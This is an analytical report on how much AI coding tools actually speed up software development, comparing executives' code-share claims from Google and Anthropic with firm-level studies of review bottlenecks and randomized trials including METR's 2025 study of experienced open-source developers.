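In a June 2025 interview, Sundar Pichai said that around 30% of Google's code used AI suggestions, "or whatever it is", but that the most important metric was how much AI had raised engineering velocity (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). Google put that increase at 10%. Pichai called the two numbers "two different things" and said velocity was tough to measure.

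Google measured velocity as hours of engineering capacity gained per week, so a 10% gain means that someone who works 40 hours gets about four more hours of work done in the same week. In the formula, a speedup of 1.10 requires *cf* − *v* to be 0.09, which is what *c* = 0.3, *f* = 0.3 and *v* = 0 give. The match is probably a coincidence, because Google's engineers certainly spent some time checking AI's work, and the 10% covers more than writing code. *14 ways Googlers use AI to work smarter* (Fitzpatrick, 2025), a post by the Google executive in charge of its core systems, attributes the gain to AI's help throughout development, including code reviews, testing and migrations. The result would also be 1.10 if AI removed 40% of the writing time, checking took 5% of the week, and AI saved another 2% of the week on reviews and tests.

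Even if the gain is real, outsiders can therefore learn little from it about how much faster people wrote code. The estimate also depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. One point in the estimate's favour is that a company trying to impress people could have cited a much larger number.

Pichai considered a 10% gain in speed a "massive number" for an organisation with tens of thousands of engineers. Fridman, who programs on the side, guessed that AI had made him about five times as productive. Both could be right, because a fivefold speedup requires AI to remove 80% of the total time. That is possible for someone who works alone, has few meetings and needs nobody's approval, but few of Google's engineers work that way.

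Semafor reported that AI's share of Google's new code had reached 75% by April 2026. Replacing *f* with 0.75 gives a speedup of 1.29 if *c* is still 0.3 and checking takes no time. This is at best a rough guess, because by then Google's engineers were using agents, which can save time on more kinds of work but also produce more code to check.

### Anthropic's eightfold and fourfold figures

Anthropic has published much larger gains, including an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code its typical engineer merges per day. At the start of its June 2026 report, Anthropic also gives an eightfold rise, but compares today's output with the years "2021-2025". The two baselines differ because lines per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025. If the 2025 level was twice the 2024 level, the five-year average was 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would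 be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The statement at the start is probably a loose summary, and the 2024 baseline is safer to quote.

Claude's share of merged code allows a rough check on the eightfold increase. An engineer now merges eight lines for every line merged in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of the code. If Claude wrote 80% of the eight, the other 1.6 lines came from elsewhere. Taken literally, this means engineers were producing 60% more code without Claude than in 2024, while also supervising Claude. More likely, the 1.6 lines include some that Claude wrote but Anthropic's records missed, as well as code from conventional generators. Claude's share would have to be 87.5% for the amount of other code to have stayed at its 2024 level. That is close to the 90% that Anthropic's leaders have claimed.

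In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, so the answers should exclude work that people took on because AI had made it easy. That makes the fourfold figure closer to a true speedup than the eightfold one, but it is based on employees' own estimates.

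Anthropic thinks both figures are probably too high. Lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and the company expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic still considers a gain of several times plausible for a significant fraction of its technical staff.

Faster coding alone could not produce a fourfold speedup unless coding had taken up at least three quarters of the working week. With *c* at 0.3, the limit is 1.43. So either the estimate is far too high or Claude was also saving a lot of time on other work. Anthropic describes one case that gives some evidence for the second explanation. In about two hours, Claude found an obscure debugging setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. This would normally take two to three days, little of it spent writing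 code. But Anthropic chose the example, so it doesn't show how much time Claude saves in a typical week.

### More lines than value

Output in lines can grow much faster than output in value, even if every line works. When code takes less effort to produce, people ask for code they would not have bothered to write themselves. Suppose a programmer used to merge 1,000 lines a week, worth 100 units to the company. With AI, the programmer finishes the same work early and uses the remaining time to add 3,000 lines of small tools, extra tests and tidying-up, worth 20 units in total. The programmer now merges four times as many lines for a fifth more value.

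Anthropic's report gives an example of work that it says would not have happened without Claude. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but it would be wrong to count them as four years' worth of output. If they would not have happened without Claude, that suggests Anthropic had not considered the errors worth four years of an engineer's time.

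AI-assisted changes also tend to be longer. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams, found that pull requests written with AI's help contained 18% more code on average. A line count doesn't show whether the extra lines are useful tests or padding.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the additional code became finished software. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparisons with people who might be using AI undetected. Developers who had adopted completion and both main kinds of agent produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits as they would have without AI, but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users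 install.

Agents that work alongside a programmer, such as Claude Code, raised lines of code by 741%, to about 8.4 times the previous level, which is close to Anthropic's eightfold figure. Releases rose by only 20%. Anthropic's engineers may well have turned more of their code into something useful than these programmers did, and releases are a coarse measure because the number of changes in each one varies widely. Still, an eightfold rise in lines is compatible with a small rise in finished software.

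Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern among users. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Many of the additional apps may have been poor, or good ones may need longer to find an audience, but the data don't show which.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily additional code can replace human effort at later stages, such as review. Their estimate of this elasticity of substitution was 0.25, where 0 would mean that code can't replace that effort at all. A simplified model with a single stage shows how restrictive this is. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort at the next stage, both equal to 1 before AI. If the two count equally, output is

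*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If people put in the same effort as before, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The effort people can put into turning code into a product limits the gain, much as the time for other work does in Amdahl's law.

### Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms

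Chen and Stratton examined where the gains disappear inside companies. Jellyfish gave them records from January 2021 to March 2026 on roughly 700,000 workers. The records combine staff information, code changes, the progress of tracked tasks, calendar events and the use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, which let them follow work from the first lines of code to delivery. Jellyfish benefits from interest in such measurements, but it reviewed the manuscript only to protect confidential information.

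The study uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted AI at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. Over the spring, pull requests per engineer rise from 10 to 13 a month at the first firm and from 10 to 11 at the second. Subtracting the second firm's rise leaves an estimated effect of two pull requests a month, or 20%. Chen and Stratton repeated this kind of comparison across hundreds of firms. They argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took, which should have little to do with how fast a firm's output was already growing.

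In the August 2026 version of the study, assistants that suggest code raised output only slightly. Agents had larger effects, as the table shows. These effects are averages for whole firms, including engineers who never used the tools. If only half the engineers at a typical firm used agents and the others' output didn't change, a 23% rise in pull requests across the firm would mean a 46% rise among users.

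Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues, the tasks in the tracking system Jira that firms close once the code is running in their product. Neither assistants nor agents raised this number by a statistically significant amount. For agents, the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%, even though lines of code had risen by 30%. The tasks might have become bigger, which would hide a real gain. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average predicted time.

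Firms could also have used the gain to employ fewer people. Total employment did not fall measurably, and the study ruled out a decline of more than 2.9%. But for engineers alone, it ruled out only declines of more than 13.8%. The study might therefore have missed a productivity gain that let firms produce as much as before with 10% fewer engineers.

Chen and Stratton revised the study in November 2026, using data up to August on 445 million work events from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) summarised the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

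| Measure | Assistants, August version | Agents, August version | Agents, November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, not significant | +30% | +44% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% | Not in Woodruff's summary |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Small rise, not significant | Not significant; more than 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time from submission to approval | Not in the study's summary | Longer | +56.1% |

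The new estimate for resolved issues, 13.7%, is above the maximum of 12% in the August version. The two aren't strictly comparable because the firms in the sample changed, but the increase may reflect better agents and more experienced users in the five additional months of data. Jellyfish described a preliminary version from January 2026 that found no significant increase in the number of features shipped. The evidence for a gain in finished work has therefore strengthened over the year, but in the latest version resolved issues still rose by less than two fifths as much as pull requests.

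### Code review as the bottleneck

Review can quickly become the bottleneck when coding speeds up. Suppose a company's programmers submit 80 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 100. Agents raise submissions by 36%, to about 109. The reviewers now fall behind by nine pull requests a week, and writing code faster only lengthens the queue. To keep up, the company has to move people from coding to review, read each change less carefully or let software do some of the reading.

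The firms in Chen and Stratton's revised study mostly took the first course. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer and drew 38.6% more comments. The larger number of changes explains the longer wait, but not why each review took more work. According to Woodruff, the extra work in the study's model comes from lower-quality code. Companies also can't easily add reviewers, because in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew that part of the code.

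Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. For a programmer who used to spend 12 hours a week writing code and four reviewing it, that would save 2.7 hours of coding and add 1.7 hours of review. The extra review would take up nearly two thirds of the time saved, although the firm would also get about a third more pull requests. If the programmer had originally spent more than 6.3 hours a week on review, coding and review together would now take longer than before.

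After seeing these figures, Woodruff withdrew his claim that most teams respond to a surge in code by approving it without reading it. He now thinks the delay shows that reviewers are doing their job, because the number of reported bugs did not rise significantly. He adds that firms that pay for analytics may be more disciplined than most.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a company where reviewers reacted differently. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. It had nearly doubled by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

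Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests by then. Automated review had come to cover more than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company's target counted merged pull requests, which gave staff a reason to approve them quickly. This may explain the contrast with Chen and Stratton's firms. Changes that programmers later had to reverse or fix did not become more common, so the lighter review had done no visible damage by the end of the study.

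After accounting for trends that affected everyone, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about half, or a factor of 1.5, to developers' AI use. This is more than Amdahl's law allows if AI only helps with writing code and *c* is 0.3. Perhaps these developers spent more of their time on code than Bain's figures suggest, or AI saved time elsewhere. Quicker approvals would also raise the number of finished changes. He and colleagues warn that developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain. They also consider the company unusually favourable to AI because it set no limits on use. The gain was larger in newer repositories and barely present in old ones.

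Many engineers outside these studies also see review as the main constraint. In the survey on AI code review that Kerner describes, half of the respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, but Anthropic reports the same problem. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more, and that verification, code review and security now did.

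How fast software output can grow therefore depends largely on whether review speeds up too. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulation of the period to 2031, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Five-year projections are uncertain, but the gap between these results is large enough to put companies under pressure to automate review. Woodruff worries that some will just approve more changes automatically, which would shorten approval times on a dashboard as much as better review would.

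Of the firms in the revised study, 79.1% had AI tools for code review, though people still did most of the reviewing. Anthropic tested Claude's code review on past failures of the claude.ai website and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. People had missed those bugs, so the tool can add to human review. But the test included none of the bugs that people catch, so it doesn't show how many of those Claude would catch too. A company would need to know that before letting Claude review code alone.

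## Early randomized trials that found developers faster

Randomized trials avoid the guesswork behind Google's 10% estimate and Anthropic's fourfold one. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers and companies ran several trials that people still cite as proof that AI speeds programmers up. They tested completion tools and similar editor features, which coding agents have since overtaken, so their results are of little use for judging the tools of 2026. But they cover the years in which executives began quoting AI code shares, and one took place inside Google.

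### Timing programmers on a single task

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelancing website, in May and June 2022 for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They randomly assigned 45 to use GitHub Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. A web server receives requests for pages and sends back the pages or an error code, but this one only had to turn one piece of text into another, with no network connection. Both groups started from a skeleton of code, could see the twelve automated tests their program had to pass, and could search the internet.

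Timing stopped when a program first passed all twelve tests. Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the control group took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%, equivalent to working 1.3 to 9 times as fast. Four people, all in the control group, took more than 300 minutes, but the result held when they were excluded.

The usual summary, "56% faster", could refer to time saved or to work done per hour. The programmers took 55.8% less time, which means they did 126% more work per hour. Peng and colleagues conflated the two when they considered what a "55.8% increase in productivity" would mean for an occupation whose American workers earned $464.8 billion in 2021. They also warned that the result might not carry over to large shared projects and that they had not examined code quality. *Sea Change in Software Development*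 (2023) nevertheless used the figure to support its statement that generative AI was having a "dramatic impact" on the field.

The set-up probably favoured Copilot. Small web servers are a common exercise, so the public code Copilot was trained on must have contained many. Participants earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours, which gave them little reason to improve code that already passed the tests. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. But the averages include only people who finished, 35 in each group. If Copilot helped some slow programmers who would otherwise have given up to finish, the comparison understates its benefit.

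Google's researchers wanted a task closer to their engineers' daily work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 of the company's software engineers to add a service that logged messages from a fictitious product. The engineers received ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar C++ code, and had to search Google's codebase, edit several files and update the tests. After everyone had received the same training, half were randomly assigned to use three AI features in their editor and the other half to switch them off. The features were code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code, and one that turns a written instruction into an edit.

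The engineers with AI took 16% less time on average, 96 minutes against 114 for the others. Individual times ranged from four minutes to four and a half hours, so a few slow people could distort an average. Paradis and colleagues therefore analysed the logarithm of the time, which compares people proportionally. On that scale the difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one as large less than 5% of the time.

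The size of the effect is less certain. AI cut the time by 26% in the estimate that adjusts only for engineers' familiarity with the language and the type of task. But by chance, 44% of the AI group said they coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group, and people who coded that much finished about a third faster. Adjusting for coding hours, seniority and earlier use of AI reduces the estimate to 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more (−0.51 to 0.03 on the logarithmic scale). The 21% therefore narrowly misses statistical significance, although the paper's abstract says that AI "significantly shortened" the time.

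Google was also testing its own tools, as the researchers acknowledge. Some engineers in the control group may have used the features every day before the trial, and having to switch them off could have slowed them down.

### Counting finished changes at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied months of ordinary work, which is hard to time, so they counted pull requests. Their data came from three companies that had tested Copilot to decide how widely to adopt it. In September 2022, Microsoft emailed an offer of Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers. Accenture, a consulting firm, offered it in July 2023 to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia, with training and encouragement from managers. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited all of its 3,054 developers in autumn 2023, in random order over about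 six weeks. After exclusions, such as people who had left or were not software developers, 4,867 remained.

Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week, with a confidence interval from 6% to 46%. Many people ignored the offer to use it, which made the effect harder to calculate. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and the rate passed 40% only after reminders in February 2023.

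Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group over the first 29 weeks. If the offer made no difference to people who ignored it, the whole increase came from those who accepted. The published estimates imply that the offer raised the share of developers using Copilot by an average of about 18 percentage points over those weeks. The users' output must then have risen by 3.9/0.18, or about 22%. Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks in which the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot, which raises the estimate for Microsoft to 27%. This method, which economists call instrumental variables, keeps the benefit of random assignment, but dividing by 0.18 also multiplies the random error more than fivefold.

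| Company | Developers analysed | Change in pull requests among Copilot users | 95% interval | Weight in the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | +2% to +53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | −19% to +55% | 30% |
| Anonymous manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26% | +6% to +46% | 100% |

Estimates with smaller standard errors get more weight, so "nearly 5,000 developers" makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but only 6% of the weight, because all of its developers had access within weeks. Of the three estimates, only Microsoft's is statistically significant by itself. The abstract of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* in *Management Science* includes the warning that "results vary across experiments", which was not in the June 2025 abstract.

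Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. The incomplete surviving data suggest that Copilot users completed 39% fewer pull requests, but the standard error is almost as large as the estimate. Including these data lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

A manager deciding whether to buy Copilot might care more about the effect of offering it to developers than the effect on those who use it. Across Microsoft and Accenture, the effect of offering it was 4.7% and not statistically significant, close to the 5% that Chen and Stratton estimated for assistants across whole firms. Cui and colleagues argue that the estimate for users is probably the better guide, because far more developers took up such tools later.

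The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger fraction of pull requests from Copilot users. At Accenture, Copilot users ran builds, which turn source code into working software, almost twice as often, but the builds succeeded 17% less often. They may have been accepting suggestions and then checking whether they worked.

A smaller workplace trial in 2024 found no measurable gain. According to *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*, Butler and colleagues enrolled 228 engineers at a multinational software company for three weeks and analysed 106 of them. The engineers came to find AI tools more useful and enjoyable, but code changes, pull requests and development time did not differ significantly between the groups. A quarter of the participants did not keep to their assigned group. The trial could easily have missed a gain of 26%, since Accenture's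 trial had three times as many developers, ran for five months and still could not establish a gain of 18%.

### Why the estimates differ

Two of the three main results are almost the same when expressed as speedups. Developers at Google took 21% less time, which is a speedup of 1.27. Completing 26% more pull requests in a week is a speedup of 1.26, if the requests stay the same size. The freelancers' speedup was much larger, at 2.26.

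The agreement may be a coincidence, because Google timed one coding task while the three companies counted the output of whole working weeks. Raising weekly output by 26% requires saving 21% of all working time. If developers spend 30% of the week writing code, Copilot would have had to remove more than two thirds of that time, which is hard to believe of a completion tool from 2022. The true gain may be nearer the bottom of the interval, since a 6% rise in output requires saving only about a fifth of the coding time. Developers may also have spent more than 30% of the week on code, or split their work into smaller pull requests.

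Differences in both the task and the participants could explain the freelancers' larger gain. The freelancers were writing a familiar kind of program nearly from scratch, whereas Google's engineers had to understand existing code and fit their changes to it. Paradis and colleagues consider the difference in participants more important, since Upwork's freelancers probably vary far more in skill and experience than Google's staff. Chance may also explain part of the gap. The interval for the freelancers starts at a 21% saving and Google's extends to 40%, so a true saving anywhere in that range would be compatible with both results.

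If AI mainly helps novices, more experienced developers should gain less from it, and the trials give this idea some support. Among the freelancers, those with fewer years of experience gained more, though the pattern was not quite statistically significant. At Microsoft, junior developers completed 40% more pull requests with Copilot and senior ones 7% more, a difference that could also be due to chance. At Google, AI seemed to help senior engineers slightly more, but that result was even less certain. The idea would fit a later trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on projects they knew well.

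Averaging such results would not give a general figure for AI's effect. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants. A single study typically used five of them. Positive findings were more common when studies relied on people's perceptions than when they used objective measures.

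The freelancers who had used Copilot estimated, on average, that it had raised their productivity by 35%. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average estimate when asked how much it would have helped them. The Copilot users may therefore have been reporting what they expected of the tool rather than what they had noticed while using it.

### The trials beside the executives' figures

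Google ran its trial in June and July 2024, just as the company's engineers were reporting that AI supplied half of the characters in their editors. It published the results that October, the same month Pichai told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of new code. The trial's 21% is the time saved on one coding task, not a share of code like Pichai's figure.

The saving is smaller over a whole working week. If engineers spend 30% of their time on tasks like the one in the trial, saving 21% of that time frees about 6% of the week, which makes them about 7% faster overall. Such tasks would have to fill about 43% of the week to produce the 10% gain in speed that Pichai cited in 2025. That is possible, since 36% of the engineers in the trial said they coded for at least five hours a day. Pichai's statement in October 2024 that AI was "boosting productivity" was therefore probably true,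 but an investor who took "more than a quarter" as a guide to the size of the boost would have expected far too much. Google had a direct estimate of time saved and could have given it alongside the share of code, although Paradis and colleagues cautioned against applying their result more broadly.

GitHub's figures are easy to misread in a similar way. In February 2023, the month the freelancers' 56% result appeared, GitHub announced that Copilot was writing 46% of its users' code. The two numbers don't confirm each other, because the 46% is a share of code, not of working time saved. If Copilot had cut its users' working time by 46%, their speedup would have been 1.85, but the upper end of the combined interval from the three companies is 1.46.

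Microsoft's trial found 27% more pull requests from people who used Copilot, which is only coincidentally close to Nadella's estimate that AI's share of code was "maybe 20, 30%". The trial had ended two years before he spoke, and it did not measure how much of the code AI wrote.

### Randomized trials of later tools

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), an observational study of Microsoft's rollout of two agents, describes the results of earlier controlled experiments as "mostly but not uniformly positive". One of the more favourable is *Echoes of AI* (2025), in which 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, worked on a small Java web application. In the first stage, the median time to add a feature was about 31% shorter with an AI assistant than without one. In the second, other developers extended the resulting code without AI. At this small scale,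 they took no measurably longer to extend code written with AI than code written without it.

Programmers can learn less when they use an AI assistant, however, and those who don't understand the code are less able to check it. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored about three quarters of a standard deviation lower on a test of what they had learned. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did much better on the test than those who had it write the code.

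There is less randomized evidence about agents. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first controlled study of developers working with agents. They found that agents reduced the effort needed to finish tasks and sometimes completed tasks that participants might not have managed. But they compared agents with copilots, among people who already used copilots regularly, so the study does not measure the gain over working without AI.

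Anthropic ran a much larger trial with social scientists, who write code to analyse data. Starting in March 2026, it randomly assigned 400 researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents to receive two months of free access to Claude Code (*Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, 2026). Six months later, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. The additional projects may still lead to papers, since six months is a short time to produce one.

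The difference in AI use between the groups was also small. For data analysis, 42% of the researchers with free access used AI, compared with 35% of the control group, and the gaps for cleaning data and checking results were 9 and 11 percentage points. As with Microsoft's emails, being offered a tool can have a much smaller effect than using it. Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to adopt agents, and they produced more research than people who had not. However, productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools, so this difference could be a selection effect.

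A trial in August 2026 could provide much better evidence on professional programmers. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm to work without AI, with a weaker Claude model, or with a choice of models that included stronger ones. Both AI groups used the models through GitHub Copilot. About 5,000 people were expected to attend. Each would attempt fourteen programming tasks in one day, split into two blocks of three and a half hours, and hidden tests would score the code. Participants would get precise specifications in one block, but in the other they would have to work out the same requirements from an interview with a colleague who doesn't program. The interview block is closer to the part of the job that Amodei expected people to keep for longer.

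The registration, last updated on 10 August 2026, includes no results. Future results will show how much more participants get right in a fixed time, rather than how much faster they finish. They may understate the benefit of AI in everyday work, because the researchers excluded every task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt when given the written specification.

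## METR's trials with experienced open-source developers

The earlier trials that found programmers faster with AI either set an artificial task or counted pull requests, which can increase just because people split their work into smaller pieces. In METR's 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues avoided both problems by timing developers on real tasks, in projects the developers had worked on for years, and having them define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. The trial ran from February to June 2025. During those months, Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code, and Nadella and Zuckerberg spoke at LlamaCon.

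### How the 2025 trial worked

METR looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It chose about 20 of the 51 people who filled in a first survey, but several dropped out, leaving 16. Their projects averaged ten years of history and 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had contributed to them for five years on average and made about 1,500 commits each. METR paid them $150 an hour.

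Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting up any task likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, with equal odds, whether to allow AI for that task. One task was to fix a program that splits text into sentences, because it returned a separate sentence for each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The developer was assigned to work without AI and finished in 24 minutes.

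On tasks where METR allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window and coding agent, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used Cursor's agent on 55% of these tasks, so the trial tested more than code completion. On tasks where METR prohibited AI, they could not use generative AI, including completion tools that run on language models. After finishing a task, developers submitted a pull request, made any corrections reviewers asked for, and reported how long they had worked before and after the review. They also recorded their screens, which let METR check the reported times and see how developers spent their time.

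### Measured and believed time

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

The simple averages differed by even more, 34%, partly because the tasks with AI happened to be harder. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for the difference with a regression:

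log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε.

Here *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if it did not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation that *A* and *F* don't explain. Because the regression uses logarithms, e^β − 1 is the percentage change in time due to AI. A 19% increase means β is about 0.17. Developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the toss could not have influenced them.

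Before starting, developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had reduced it by 20%. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take 46 or 48 minutes with it, but the measured effect implies 71 minutes. METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, whose predictions were further off, with average reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

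The developers had some idea of how long tasks would take and where AI would help more. Tasks they expected to be long usually were, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast that it would save at least a third of the time. But they were wrong about AI's overall effect. Experience may not correct such a mistake, because a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

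METR considered this gap a more robust finding than the slowdown and more likely to apply elsewhere. The confidence interval supports that view, because even with a true slowdown of only 2%, the developers' belief afterwards was 22 percentage points too optimistic. METR still put the slowdown in the title of its main chart because it was confident that it had measured a real effect among these developers.

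The gap is a reason to distrust large self-reported gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could inspect public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

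The 2025 gap can't be used as a standard correction because it can be measured in two ways that give different results. A reported threefold speedup means taking 67% less time. If people always overestimate the time saved by 39 percentage points, the true saving is 28% and the speedup is 1.4. If tasks instead always take about 1.5 times as long as people believe (1.19/0.80), the true speedup is 2. The trial gives no reason to prefer either correction, and people may have become better or worse at judging their speed since.

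METR has used the finding in a more limited way. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the wording of the questions and its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

### Explanations for the slowdown

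Developers were free not to use AI, so it should not have slowed them down if they had correctly judged when it would help. Over-optimism probably led them to use it too much. This is one of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown that Becker and colleagues examined. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not decide about the other ten. They treat these findings as suggestive, because 246 tasks are too few for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

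Familiarity with the code is another likely cause. AI slowed developers more on familiar types of task and on tasks they could do from memory. It seemed more useful when they were learning something. One developer, who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points, such as before a commit), thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. The two earlier trials that timed a single task used code that was new to the participants.

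The projects' size and history also seem to have made AI less useful. Developers reported that it edited unrelated parts of the code or put changes in the wrong place. They also knew things that nobody had written down. One explained that a particular line had to stay because older data depended on it, information the model had no access to.

AI's output was often not good enough to keep. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code by hand.

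The screen recordings show where some of the extra time went. When AI was available, developers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output, and 4% waiting for it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, those two activities take about 15 minutes, which would not account for the extra 19 even if AI saved no time elsewhere. Developers also spent time writing prompts, and they were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time than without AI.

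High quality standards may have contributed too, since these projects expect thorough tests, documentation and a consistent style. METR had early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often produce the core of a change but left out tests or documentation. Most of the delay came before review, though. Corrections after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, and the difference could be due to chance. Developers had probably done most of the polishing by then, since they all said they submitted only high-quality pull requests.

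Newer agents' code also fell short of such standards. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a machine-translated list of its research notes, summarises a March 2026 study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed automated tests.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether their own choices had produced the slowdown.

| Tasks or measure used | Extra time with AI |
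|---|---|
| All 246 tasks | 19% |
| Without 25 early tasks that METR had randomized differently | 20% |
| Only developers who left no assigned task unfinished by accident | 21% |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Length of screen recordings instead of reported time | 25% |
| Extreme assumptions about 27 tasks that had not gone through review | 14% to 23% |

METR found AI use in only three of 54 recordings of tasks where it had prohibited AI. Developers also used no AI in about 16% of the recordings of tasks where AI was allowed. Both behaviors would tend to make the two sets of tasks more alike, so they are unlikely to have caused the slowdown.

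### Objections to the trial

METR randomized tasks, not developers, so the number of tasks matters more than the number of developers for judging whether AI slowed these particular people. METR estimates that it slowed three quarters of them. But 16 developers is a very small sample, which limits what the trial can show about anyone else. When Becker and colleagues allowed for chance in who took part as well as in the tasks, the confidence interval became somewhat wider. The original interval ends only two percentage points from no change, so the slowdown might not have been statistically significant with a different group of developers.

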